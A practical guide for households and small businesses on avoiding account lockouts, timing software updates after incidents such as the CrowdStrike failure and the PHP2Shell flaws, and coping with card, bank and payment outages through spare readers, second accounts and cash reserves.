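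A click also doesn't always lead to a break-in. In the university's records, people clicked on 12% of messages, but they typed in a password only about 3% of the time when a message asked for one. For a small firm, the better investment is a sign-in method that still protects the account after someone has clicked. This protection matters more as attackers improve, and Murray and colleagues estimate that getting into a system is one of the three stages of an attack where AI helps most. Staff still need to know whom to tell when they make a mistake, and that nobody will punish them for it.

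### How owners lock themselves out

The most common trap is relying on a single phone. If the same phone holds the app for codes, receives the text messages and stores the passkeys, losing it cuts off all three ways in. A replacement SIM card will get text messages working again, usually within a day or so, but it won't restore codes from an app that was never backed up.

Most large services offer recovery codes for this situation, each of which works once without the phone. People often save them in the same online storage that the codes unlock, or in a password manager that needs the lost phone to open.

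Small firms often depend on one person for access to their software. Suppose a café's manager set up the till software with a personal email address and is the only administrator. If the manager leaves after a quarrel, the owner can still sell coffee but can't change a price, remove the manager's access or download the accounts. The vendor may take weeks to decide who owns the account, with good reason, because an impostor would tell the same story.

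Vendors also close accounts. Hawksley cites a 2022 New York Times report about a father who had photographed his small son for a doctor. Google's automatic system flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google did not reopen the account. His mobile number was also with Google, so he could no longer receive security codes for accounts elsewhere. Anyone who uses the "sign in with Google" button on other sites could lose access to them in the same way.

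### A setup for the household and the café

| Risk | Household | Café |
|---|---|---|
| One phone is the only key | A hardware key at home as a second way into each parent's email | Two hardware keys for each administrator, one kept off the premises |
| Codes locked inside the account | Printed codes with the passports | Printed codes in the safe, with a second set at the owner's home |
| One person holds the login | Each parent can open the pharmacy and doctor's apps on their own phone | Two administrators for email, till and payroll, and a separate login for every worker |
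| The vendor closes the account | Separate copies of photos and contacts; a second email address from another company | A domain name held with a separate company, and a monthly export of records |

If the café's email address ends in its own domain name instead of gmail.com, the owner rents that name from a company called a registrar. Other mail systems use a record there to find where to deliver the café's messages. If the email vendor suspends the account, the owner can open one with another vendor, change the record and receive new mail at the old address, usually within a day. Old messages come back only if the café kept a copy. This won't work if the owner rented the name through the email vendor, or if the registrar sends its sign-in codes to the suspended mailbox, so the registrar's account needs a different email address.

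Hardware keys cost very roughly 30 each. Buying four every five years and spending two hours a year on them, at 25 an hour, costs 74 a year. If a hijacked mailbox would cost the café 4,000, the setup breaks even when the yearly chance of a hijacking is just under 2%, not counting any lockouts it prevents.

Once a year, test the setup:

1. Put the main phone in a drawer and sign in to email on a device that has never opened it, using only the spare key or a printed code. Cross out the code you used.
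2. Ask the second administrator, or the other parent, to do the same without help.
3. Look through the devices, passkeys, phone numbers and recovery addresses registered on each important account, and remove any you don't recognise. An intruder may have added one to get back in after you change the password.
4. Check the mailbox for forwarding rules you didn't create. Criminals use them to read or hide messages about payments.
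5. Close the logins of anyone who has left.
6. Check when the domain name expires and whether the payment card on file still works.

### Why small firms don't do this

Inconvenience is one reason some small firms don't use multi-factor authentication. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 36% of 1,132 IT professionals name it as the security practice that causes most friction, twice as many as name any other. Kaseya, which ran the survey, sells software to IT teams. Every worker who signs in has to use multi-factor authentication, and someone has to help those who get stuck. In a café with no IT team, that falls to the owner. The survey also found that insurance or legal requirements prompt security spending as often as attacks do, but small firms without insurance don't face that pressure.

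In *Mind the Gap*, Chang, Heller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who make security decisions at Israeli firms with 6 to 100 staff, and surveyed 322 more. Many assumed that anything in the cloud was safe and backed up, and did not check the details. Some thought training staff was pointless, and some left security entirely to outside professionals. Relying on a professional can be sensible, but that person may then hold the only administrator login.

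One interviewee in financial services needed access to 300 clients' bank accounts, and the clients had handed over their passwords. Some of the logins allowed payments as well as viewing. The interviewee knew that something could go wrong even if nobody meant harm, but couldn't do the job without access. Where a bank lets clients give their accountant a separate, view-only login, the accountant can do the same work without being able to move money.

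## Installing updates: how soon, and by whom

People who don't install an update leave open a flaw that criminals may already be using, but if everyone installs a faulty update at once, it can stop all their machines together. The two serious flaws in the web programming language PHP in October 2026 are a large recent example of the first risk, and the faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 is one of the second. Suppliers decided most of what happened in both cases, but the owner of a laptop, a website or a till still has some choice about when to update.

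### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches companies' computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers running Falcon a small data file meant to help detect new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the file contained an error, and that a bug in the software that checks such files let it through. When Falcon read the file, it tried to use memory that was out of bounds, and Windows crashed.

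CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off or offline during that time were unaffected. It was mid-afternoon in Melbourne but just after midnight in New York, so an American office that shut down its computers in the evening would have escaped. Affected computers could not simply download a correction, so someone had to repair each one by hand.

Even customers who were cautious about updates could not have delayed the file. Falcon's settings let them stay one or two versions behind the newest release, so that other people would run into any faults first. But those settings covered only the program itself, which CrowdStrike released in stages, beginning with its own computers. Data files went to everyone at once because they were meant for responding quickly to new attacks. iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates* points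 out that computers applied the file instantly because customers lacked this control. Anyone who delays updates should therefore check which kinds of update the setting covers.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If CrowdStrike had sent it to a random 1% of the affected devices first and stopped the release after noticing the crashes, about 85,000 would have failed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company has since added release stages. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that customers can also now choose where and when to install these files. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows computers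 running Falcon to be back online.

The best measurements of the damage come from American hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours to detect ransomware, so they could compare the day of the outage with the weeks around it. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and renewing prescriptions. About 58% of the disruptions they timed ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days.

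Some of those 759 hospitals may have had unrelated problems. One of the study's two methods checked whether a hospital's patient-record system answered requests. It recorded 128 failures on 19 July, compared with about six a day in the previous two weeks. The other method counted how many of a hospital's internet addresses responded. For 460 of the hospitals, only this second method showed a disruption, and the paper gives no figure for how many disruptions the method finds on an ordinary day. The study covers only hospitals that use one vendor's records software, and it can't show whether any patient came to harm.

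Small firms mostly escaped direct damage. Anderson (2024), in *Microsoft-CrowdStrike Outage*, reports a survey in which the research company Canalys asked 170 IT resellers and service firms which of their customers the failure had mainly hit.

| Customers mainly affected | Share of IT firms |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Large (more than 500 staff) | 28% |
| All sizes alike | 16% |
| Midsize (100 to 499 staff) | 14% |
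| Small (fewer than 100 staff) | 10% |

Canalys noted that the IT firms it surveys work mostly with small businesses. That makes the result more convincing, since such firms would be expected to name small clients most often. CrowdStrike began by selling to large companies, which probably explains the pattern.

An IT firm is most likely to notice crashes on the computers it looks after. It might not count a client as affected if the client's own computers worked but its payroll or contract-signing service was down. The failure reached several of the businesses that D'Innocenzio and Hadero interviewed in this way. Small firms whose computers did crash also had less help. CrowdStrike had posted repair instructions online, but an academic warned that less technical owners could find them intimidating. Small firms were therefore less likely to be hit directly, but those that were probably recovered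 more slowly.

### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites rely on PHP, including every site that uses WordPress, the most popular program for building websites. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws that security researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell. According to ABC News' *Urgent security fix issued* (2026), the flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and could let attackers take over a web server. Britain's NCSC advised organisations that couldn't install the fixes promptly to consider taking their systems offline.

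The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could find a way to exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif found a way with the help of AI and told the foundation that looks after PHP. A coalition that OpenAI says it led spent about two months preparing fixes. The biggest web hosts, the companies that keep other people's websites running, received the fixes before the public release.

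Sharing a fix early protects many sites at once, but every extra person who knows about a flaw could leak it. The flaw stayed largely secret, but on 17 October, four days before the release, Amazon recorded an attempted attack on a decoy server that it runs to attract attackers. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that it didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

Attackers moved quickly once the flaws were public. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security company's network first blocked an attempt about three hours before the official description appeared, and that attempts had come from 1,187 internet addresses by the end of the fifth day. Few of these attempts seem to have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes successful break-ins on a decoy that a researcher had made deliberately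 easy to attack, but no widespread success by 26 October. Tsai later added a report from the security firm Dream of a campaign that had taken control of 25 servers.

Whittaker says the feared wave of break-ins did not come because the early fixes worked and the flaws were hard to exploit. The second reason probably mattered more. Millions of websites and servers still had no fix at the end of October, and criminals would have broken into them if the attack had been easy. Early fixes would matter far more with an easier flaw, and some security firms say they already have reliable, unpublished ways of exploiting this one.

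### Why a small site depended on its host

The owner of a small website usually can't choose when its server is updated. Reclaim Hosting, whose customers include many schools, published an unusually clear account of what each kind of customer had to do. The table draws on Jadin (2026), *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell*.

| Arrangement | What the host did | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting, with many sites on servers that the host runs | Installed the fix within a day of its release | Nothing |
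| Managed hosting, where the host also looks after the site's software | Installed the fix and moved sites off old versions of PHP | Check that the site still worked, if it had been on an old version |
| Rented cloud space, where customers run their own copy of PHP | Offered a fixed version the day after release | Switch to it by 27 October |

Customers who paid for the most control therefore had the most to do, and some had not done it by 5 November, when Reclaim was still moving the last of them itself. Reclaim also could not offer its cloud customers the fixed version until its supplier, Virtuozzo, had prepared it. By its own account, Reclaim saw no sign of a break-in.

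Larger hosts did much the same. DreamHost announced that it had installed the fix across its whole network. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), people who ran their own servers spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. If a former volunteer set up a clinic's website on a rented server, the clinic may have nobody to do this. It should move the site to shared or managed hosting unless it has someone who can install an urgent fix on the day it comes out.

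### Comparing the two risks

Whether to wait before installing an update depends on two expected losses:

chance of an attack during the delay × loss from the attack

chance that the update is bad × loss from the bad update

If the figure for attacks is higher than the figure for faulty updates, it is better to install the update immediately. If it is lower, waiting may help, but only with faults that the vendor finds and fixes in the meantime.

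An attack usually does much more harm than a bad update. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article on the CrowdStrike failure, cites figures showing that a hospital forced onto its emergency procedures by an attack stays on them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million. Most of the disruptions that Tully and colleagues timed in July 2024 ended within six hours. Because 24 days is 96 times as long as six hours, a bad update would have to be about 100 times as likely as an attack to justify waiting, judged by length of disruption alone. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a typical case, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

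The next table uses invented figures for the clinic's laptop and website and the café's till. The last row gives the delay at which the two expected losses are equal, assuming that waiting avoids every bad update.

| | Laptop | Booking website | Till |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack per day of delay | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss from the attack | 30,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
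| Expected loss per day of delay | 3 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the update is bad | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| Loss from the bad update | 200 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Expected loss from the update | 0.20 | 6 | 2.40 |
| Break-even delay | 1.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 48 days |

The chance of an attack is the hardest figure to estimate. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of known flaws, so waiting to fix any one of them is usually harmless. But updates often come in bundles. If a month's bundle fixes 100 flaws on the clinic's laptop, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers will exploit at least one somewhere is about 76% (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). They might still not attack the laptop, and the figure in the table accounts for that. Even if the daily chance were ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000, the break-even delay would be only 16 hours.

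The website's 1 in 100 is a fair guess at what an owner might have feared on 21 October, but in hindsight it looks too high. Suppose a million sites had no fix and attackers broke into 2,500 servers in four days, 100 times the 25 in Dream's report. Each site's chance of a break-in would then have been about 0.06% a day, and the break-even delay about one day. Owners could not have known this at the time, and a flaw that was easier to exploit could have justified the first guess.

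PHP is also a poor guide to how quickly attackers exploit flaws in general, because it runs on an enormous number of servers and its flaws made headlines, so attackers and researchers turned to it at once. Most flaws attract less interest. But the attempts before the release show that people who wait for news of attacks may wait too long.

### How soon to install

On phones and laptops, it's best to let security updates install automatically and to restart the device when it asks. Many fixes take effect only after a restart, so a laptop that someone closes each evening but doesn't restart can stay exposed for weeks. Major new versions, which change how the system looks and works, are more likely to cause problems with an old printer or program. The maker usually keeps sending security fixes for the previous version for a while, so you can reasonably wait a few weeks to install a major version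 as long as those fixes keep arriving.

Anything that strangers can reach over the internet should get its security updates the same day, and within hours if attackers are already using the flaw. This includes websites, remote access to an office computer, and storage devices that their owners access from outside the home. In the table, the clinic's website breaks even in less than two hours, so the host should install its updates automatically.

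The NCSC's advice to consider going offline makes sense for some sites and not others. In the example, the clinic loses an expected 100 for each day it stays online without the fix, but it would certainly lose 300 for each day without online booking. Going offline would save money only if the daily chance of an attack were above 3%. A charity whose site only gives its address and opening hours might lose 20 a day by taking it down. If an attack would cause it the same loss as the clinic, it would break even at a daily chance of 0.2%.

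It makes sense to delay updates to the till, because it matters so much during the day and, in this example, connects only to its vendor. Suppose the vendor corrects 80% of bad updates within a week. Waiting a week then avoids an expected loss of 1.92 (80% of 2.40) and adds 0.35 in risk of attack. A second week would add another 0.35 and avoid at most the remaining 0.48, so there is little reason to wait longer. A delay also needs an end date, or people forget the update altogether.

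If criminals start to attack the till software itself, and the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 1,000 each day, the expected cost of each day's delay would be 5, more than the expected cost of a bad update. The owner should then install the update that evening.

Installing updates after closing time is nearly always better than before opening, since it leaves the night to get help or go back to the previous version. A café with two tills can update one and use it for a day before updating the other, a small version of the staged release that CrowdStrike lacked. If the vendor controls the timing, as many do, the owner can ask for a night-time slot, and should keep order pads ready in any case.

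Waiting to install an update helps only because other people install it sooner and run into its faults first. If every café waited a week, nobody would find the fault during that week, and it would reach all of them on the eighth day. Vendors avoid this problem when they send an update to a small random group first and watch that group for crashes, instead of relying on customers who install early.

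A managed service provider can try each update on a few of its own computers, then on those of a few volunteer clients, before installing it for everyone. Clients should ask how long this takes for ordinary and urgent updates. But a provider that approves a bad update can stop all its clients' computers at once.

Preparing for a bad update takes a few minutes. Many Windows laptops encrypt their disks, and the repair tools may then ask for a 48-digit recovery key. Often the only copy is in the owner's Microsoft account, which is hard to open if the owner relied on that laptop to sign in. Owners can print the key and keep it with their backup codes. It also helps to have one device that runs a different operating system. The CrowdStrike file crashed Windows computers but not Macs, so an office with one of each could still have read its email.

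### Devices that no longer get updates

Every device and program eventually stops getting fixes. PHP's developers support each version for four years, and the October fixes covered only version 8.2 and later. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that many servers were running outdated versions. At Reclaim, the amount of work the emergency caused on each service depended largely on how much old PHP it ran. The company had to move about 34 schools to a newer system in bulk. For some others it used a fix adapted for older PHP, which a small site's owner would struggle to do alone. Reclaim used to keep old versions for customers whose sites needed them, but now removes each version when its support ends.

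Owners of old websites often put off upgrading because a theme or booking form might break. That risk is real, but owners can choose when to take it. Upgrading on a quiet day, with time to test the site, is much easier than upgrading during an emergency. Most hosts' control panels show which version of PHP a site uses, and the PHP website lists the date when support for it ends.

Old routers and storage boxes can contain PHP too, often without their owners knowing. Sanabria rates them as low risk for these flaws as long as untrusted networks can't reach them, and advises dealing with websites first. Most home routers meet that condition because their settings page opens only from inside the home. A storage box that its owner can open from a holiday flat may not.

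PHP isn't the only software on a router, though, and criminals take over old models through other flaws. To reduce the risk from one that no longer gets updates:

1. Look up the model on the maker's website to see whether it still gets updates.
2. Turn off remote management, the setting that lets someone change the router from outside the home.
3. Change the administrator password if it is still the one on the label.
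4. Ask the broadband company for a replacement, which may be free.

A new router that costs 60 and gets updates for six years costs 10 a year. If a hijacked router would cost the household 500 in stolen money and lost time, replacing the old one is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a hijack by at least 2 percentage points a year. The case for replacement is marginal for a router with remote management switched off, and stronger for a café that uses the same connection for its card reader.

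Windows 10 computers are a bigger problem, because people read email and open attachments on them. Microsoft ended free support in October 2025. Home users could sign up for extended security updates, originally due to run for one more year, and businesses could pay for up to three. A Windows 10 computer without these updates keeps working normally, so its owner may not notice that the fixes have stopped. The Windows Update page in its settings shows when it last received a fix.

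If the computer is new enough, the upgrade to Windows 11 is free. If it isn't, someone comfortable with computers can install Linux, a free operating system that still gets updates, though some Windows programs won't run on it. Otherwise it's best to stop using the machine for email, banking and customer records. A café could still keep it offline to print menus or play saved music. An up-to-date browser or antivirus program blocks some attacks, but it doesn't fix the flaws in Windows itself.

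### What automatic updates do for a household

Automatic updates mainly shorten the time that a known flaw stays open. If a parent installs everything on the first of each month, a fix released on a random day waits about 15 days on average. If the devices check for updates and install them every night, the fix waits less than a day, and nobody has to remember to install it.

Phone makers often release updates in waves, so a phone set to update itself may wait days or even weeks. This protects households from a bad update, but it leaves them exposed for longer when attackers are already using a flaw. If the news reports an urgent fix for a phone, it is safer to install it manually from the phone's settings than to wait.

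A faulty automatic update can also harm a household, but this is a much smaller danger. Even if a failure as large as CrowdStrike's happened every year and struck Windows computers at random, a given machine would have less than a 1% chance of being hit each year. The household would usually still have a phone to use, and its photos would be safe if it had a separate copy. Home computers were unlikely to be running Falcon, which CrowdStrike sells mainly to businesses.

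Automatic updates can stop without any obvious sign. A phone with full storage may have no room for them, a tablet left in a drawer never downloads them, and a television may have the setting turned off. Households and small organisations can catch this by checking the date of the last update on each device twice a year, including the router and the thermostat. If the date is more than a few months old, either the device has a fault that needs fixing or its maker has stopped supporting it.

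## Paying and being paid when banks or card systems fail

A café whose devices are all up to date can still be unable to take card payments, because each payment passes through companies the owner may never have dealt with. When one such company's systems failed during an England football match on 23 June 2026, pubs across Britain had to ask for cash.

### The links in a card payment

When a customer taps a card, five things have to work within a few seconds.

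1. The terminal reads the card and the amount.
2. The shop's internet line carries the request out.
3. The processor, also called the acquirer, receives it. This is the company that collects card payments for the shop.
4. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, passes it to the customer's bank.
5. The customer's bank checks the account and approves or refuses the payment.

The money from a card sale arrives later, when the customer's bank pays the processor and the processor pays the shop's bank. A fault at the shop's bank therefore doesn't stop sales, but it can stop the owner from spending the takings.

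One failure can halt the whole payment chain unless the company concerned has prepared for it, according to *Even a prolonged service disruption will not stop in-store payments*, an assessment by Finance Finland, the financial industry's trade body. As an example with invented numbers, if each of the five links worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, a café open 3,000 hours a year would lose about 3 hours of payments to failures in any one link and about 15 hours to failures across the chain.

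A second card reader that uses mobile data and a different processor backs up the terminal, the internet line and the processor. The café would then lose about 6 hours, nearly all of them to faults at card networks and customers' banks. Even those faults would rarely stop every sale, because customers use different networks and banks.

| What fails | Cash | Second reader on mobile data, with another processor | Offline mode on the main terminal | Invoice that the customer pays by bank transfer |
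|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Broadband | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Processor | Works | Works | Sometimes works | Works |
| Card network | Works | Works for cards from other networks | Sometimes works | Works |
| Customer's bank | Works, if the customer already has some | Works for cards from other banks | Sometimes works | Works once the bank recovers |
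| Shop's bank | Works | Works, but the money may arrive late | Works, but the money may arrive late | Works, if the shop gives an account at a second bank |
| Power | Works | Works until the battery runs out | Works until the battery runs out | Works once the power returns |

*Offline payments*, a guide from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, explains how a card terminal in offline mode takes a payment without outside approval. The customer inserts the card and types the PIN. If the card has an offline function, its chip approves the purchase, up to a certain amount. The terminal stores the payment and sends it to the processor when the connection returns.

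Offline mode works best when the terminal has clearly lost its connection. If the terminal can still reach a processor that is malfunctioning, it may show an error or refuse the payment instead of switching to offline mode. The owner should ask the provider what happens in that case, and who bears the loss if the customer's bank later refuses a stored payment.

Invoices suit businesses that know their customers. Suppose a private clinic sees 20 patients a day, who each normally pay 60 by card. Cancelling a day's appointments during a card outage would lose it 1,200, while sending invoices would lose it 60 if 5% of patients never paid. A café can't chase a stranger for the price of a coffee, but it can keep a list of what its regulars owe.

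### The Worldpay failure

Worldpay, one of the world's largest payment processors, failed on the evening of England's World Cup match against Ghana. Ingham (2026), in *Worldpay outage leaves pubs and shops scrambling for cash during England match*, reports that card payments stopped at pubs, restaurants and some branches of the supermarket Tesco. Several pubs put up notices saying they could take only cash, and people queued at cash machines. Worldpay said a power failure outside the company had made its approval of payments unreliable.

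Adams (2026) points out in *Worldpay's World Cup outage puts payments resiliency in the spotlight* that the timing made the outage worse for small firms, which had expected a rush of sales during the match. A pub can't easily recover those sales the next day.

Ingham writes that venues with a second terminal from another acquirer, a float of cash or an offline option kept serving while others turned customers away. The article names none of these venues, so it doesn't show how many had a fallback or how well each kind worked. A second terminal should certainly have helped, because only Worldpay failed. But card readers of different brands can use the same processor, so a shop that already uses Worldpay should ask which company processes the second reader's payments before buying it.

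Smaller card failures get much less attention. In a talk on Finnish payments, *The Show Goes On in Finland*, Klepp (2026) describes disruptions as normal and says many never reached the news. In one shopping centre, cards failed in several shops while cash still worked.

In *Preparedness for making payments at points of sale*, Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, recommends that shops have offline payments, terminals that accept more than one card network, and payment requests by QR code or phone app, which don't need a terminal. It also recommends a backup till that doesn't depend on the main one, with some change for each. Staff need to practise using these fallbacks, since a café's Saturday worker, for example, may never have seen the spare card reader.

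### What card failures cost a café

FreedomPay, a company that sells payment systems, has published one of the few estimates of how often businesses lose card payments. It surveyed 2,000 Australian consumers and 200 business managers, according to Dynamic Business' *Payment outages put up to AU$3.1 billion of sales at risk*. The businesses reported an average of five disruptions a year, lasting 136 minutes each, or 680 minutes in total.

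The café takes 200 an hour, 80% of it by card. In 680 minutes it would take about 1,800 by card (680 ÷ 60 × 200 × 0.8). It keeps 60% of each sale after paying for ingredients, so losing all those sales would cost it about 1,100 a year.

That is an upper estimate, because it assumes that every card customer leaves without buying anything. Some would pay cash, wait or come back later. In the survey, 18% of consumers had abandoned a purchase during their last disruption. At that rate, the café would lose about 330 in sales and 200 in margin.

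The true loss for a café without any fallback is probably between 200 and 1,100. The 18% may be too low for such a café because it comes from shops as they are, and 53% of the businesses could process cards offline. But FreedomPay attributes 37% of the sales at risk to power cuts, when the café couldn't run its coffee machine anyway, and the managers may have come from bigger businesses with more equipment to go wrong. FreedomPay also benefits if owners think failures are frequent and expensive, so it is sensible to test a decision against a much lower figure too.

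Suppose a simple second card reader costs 50, lasts five years and connects through the owner's phone. If testing and charging it takes two hours a year, valued at 25 an hour, the total cost is 60 a year. These readers often charge a higher fee per sale, but this hardly matters if the café uses one only a few times a year.

| Hours without cards each year | Margin at risk if every card customer leaves | Margin at risk if 18% leave |
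|---|---|---|
| 11.3 (the survey's average) | 1,088 | 196 |
| 2.8 (a quarter of it) | 272 | 49 |
| 1.1 (a tenth of it) | 109 | 20 |

At the survey's average, the reader is clearly worth buying even if it saves only a third of the sales the café would otherwise lose. At a quarter of the average, it pays for itself only if it saves more than 22% of the card sales at risk. An owner whose card payments fail for an hour a year and whose customers are patient can reasonably do without it. A pub with television screens has more reason to buy one, because it may take a large part of its week's money in a single evening.

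A spare card reader will probably save very few sales unless staff can start using it within minutes. FreedomPay found that Australian shoppers tolerate about five minutes' delay and abandon the purchase after 10 or 11, while British shoppers wait 13 minutes. Staff should keep the spare reader near the till, charged and signed in, and every shift should include someone who has used it.

Cash is cheaper to prepare for, but it works only if customers carry it. In the survey, 48% of baby boomers always carried cash, compared with 16% of millennials and 13% of Generation Z. A café full of students would therefore lose most of its sales if it could take only cash. A cash float is still worth keeping, since it costs only the interest on the money in it.

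### When the bank itself fails

On Monday 16 November 2026, a technical fault disrupted payments and transfers at JPMorgan Chase, one of America's largest banks. WSB-TV's *Banking outage leaves local business owner unable to pay employees* (2026) reports that Valeria Acosta, who owns a business in Buford, Georgia, could not access the company's account online or pay the staff, and that the bank could not say when the service would return.

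Chase said that some transactions were taking longer than usual but that customers could still access their accounts and money. Acosta disagreed. Both statements could be accurate, since a bank can have the money safely recorded while some customers can't reach it. The employees went without their pay that day.

Thousands of customers at Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Truist also reported trouble. The five banks may not all have failed, because a Wells Fargo customer who tried to send money to someone at Chase would have seen the transfer stall and might have blamed Wells Fargo. *How you can prepare in case of another bank outage* (Stanek, 2026) lists trouble with signing in, checking balances and sending money through Zelle, an American service that moves money between accounts at different banks. The banks fixed the problems fairly quickly.

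The café's fallback for a payroll program failure is to repeat last month's wage payments through the bank, which won't work if the bank's systems are down. The cheapest remedy is to pay wages two days before they are due, which leaves time for a one-day failure to pass and loses almost no interest.

The other remedy is an account at a second bank with enough in it for one round of wages. If the café pays 3,500 a week in wages and could earn 3% on that money elsewhere, keeping it in the account costs 105 a year in lost interest. The owner should open the account and enter the employees' bank details well in advance, because banks can take days or weeks to approve a business account and may limit the first payments to new recipients.

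Whether a café needs a small cash reserve for wage advances depends on its staff. Many people can wait a day for their wages, but someone whose rent leaves their account that night can't. An advance would help that person, provided the owner records the payment for tax.

Norges Bank's *A practical guide to payment preparedness* advises people to hold accounts at more than one bank, with some money in each. A second account with a week's spending money would let a household keep buying food while its main bank was down. The second account's card should, if possible, use a different network from the first, so that it also helps when Visa or Mastercard fails.

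Finland has prepared a national backup account system that would take over key services if a bank could not use its normal systems, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Securing daily payments*. Customers could make transfers, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from at least some machines, but could not use credit cards. They do not have to sign up.

### How people use cash in a crisis

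The most thorough recent study of cash in emergencies is *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), published by the European Central Bank (ECB). It examines four crises: the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Greek debt crisis and the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. It uses daily records of how many banknotes central banks issued, or of withdrawals from cash machines. A statistical model estimates what demand would have been without the crisis, based on earlier patterns and, where possible, on places the crisis had not reached. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and modelled demand.

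Demand for cash rose in all four crises. In five euro countries near Ukraine or Russia, the daily issue of banknotes was about 36% higher than expected in the first month of the war. In Greece, people withdrew about €11.2 billion extra over roughly six months as the debt crisis worsened.

The blackout is the case most like a payment failure. It began shortly after noon, and card terminals, phone payments and many cash machines stopped working for hours. Card spending in shops fell by 41% to 42% in the affected areas, and online spending across Spain fell by about 54%. People who already had banknotes could still pay with them. An earlier ECB survey found that 39% of Spaniards kept a cash reserve at home.

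Cash withdrawals in mainland Spain collapsed during the blackout because the machines were off. In the following days they ran at 3.8 times their normal level, compared with the 2.7 times a model predicted if people were only making up for missed withdrawals. Presumably some people were replacing notes they had spent and others had decided to keep more cash at home. Withdrawals also jumped in the Balearic and Canary Islands, which never lost power.

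Faella and Zamora-Pérez conclude that cash works as a "spare tire" for the payment system. The comparison is fair for people who had cash at home when card payments failed. But three of the four crises did not stop card payments, so those three show that people want banknotes when they are frightened, not that they needed them to buy food. The study also doesn't measure how many households with cash managed to buy what they needed. The ECB, which is responsible for issuing euro banknotes, has some interest in showing that they are useful.

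Households need to have a cash reserve at home before anything fails, because demand for cash peaks when cash machines are least likely to provide it.

### How much cash to keep

Official advice on how much cash to keep varies widely. The Riksbank's *Recommendations to the general public regarding payments* suggests 1,000 kronor (roughly €90) for each adult, which should cover a week of essential purchases according to its *New recommendations for public payment preparedness*. The figure came from the Swedish Consumer Agency's estimates of typical spending on food, according to Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026). Faella and Zamora-Pérez summarise the Dutch, Austrian and Finnish advice, and Fiscal Requirements' *Denmark's National Bank updates guidance on payment system failures* summarises the Danish advice.

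| Country | Suggested cash | Other ways to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | About €90 per adult, for a week | Cards from two networks, a physical card with its PIN, and the phone payment service Swish |
| Netherlands, Austria, Finland | About €70 to €100 per person, or enough for about three days | Finland also suggests an instant payment app |
| Denmark | About €34 per adult, in small notes and coins | Two cards from different banks, and a phone payment app |
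| Norway | No fixed sum | Several cards, and accounts at more than one bank |

The Swedish sum works out at about €13 a day, and the Dutch, Austrian and Finnish sums at €23 to €33. The Danish sum would barely last a family a day or two. Denmark can probably suggest less because most Danish cards already work offline. The official figures are therefore a guide to what cash has to cover in each country rather than a measurement of what a household needs.

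Norway's advice leaves each household to decide how much cash to keep, because the amount depends on the food and other supplies it already has. The family of four could start with enough for three days of food, fares and medicine. At €25 a day each, that is €300. If the money could earn 3% in a bank, keeping it at home costs €9 a year in lost interest. If the yearly chance of a burglar finding it is 1%, theft adds an expected €3. That €12 a year is a small price for being able to eat and travel during a three-day failure. Keeping several thousand euros at home makes little sense, because these costs rise with the sum and home insurance often limits how much stolen cash it will replace.

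Small notes are better than large ones because a shop that can suddenly take only cash soon runs out of change. The Riksbank says that less than the full sum still helps, so households that can't set aside €300 can keep a smaller amount. The cash should stay out of everyday use, or it will gradually be spent on small purchases. Spending and replacing the notes once a year keeps them current.

Just over 40% of Swedish households already hold at least the recommended amount of cash, according to Capital Business. Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) reports that 42% of Norwegians have set cash aside for emergencies. The median amount is 2,000 kroner and the average just over 4,000, so a few people hold much more than the rest.

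### When cash doesn't work

Some shops refuse cash, which led Sweden, where few people use it, to change its law. Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills have had to accept cash up to a set amount (Yttergren, 2026, *Ny kontantlag i matbutiker 1 juli 2026*). *Schwedische Renaissance des Bargelds* (Bergt, 2026), a German commentary, called the change sensible. On the eve of the law, Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported that one food shop was refusing cash despite the coming change.

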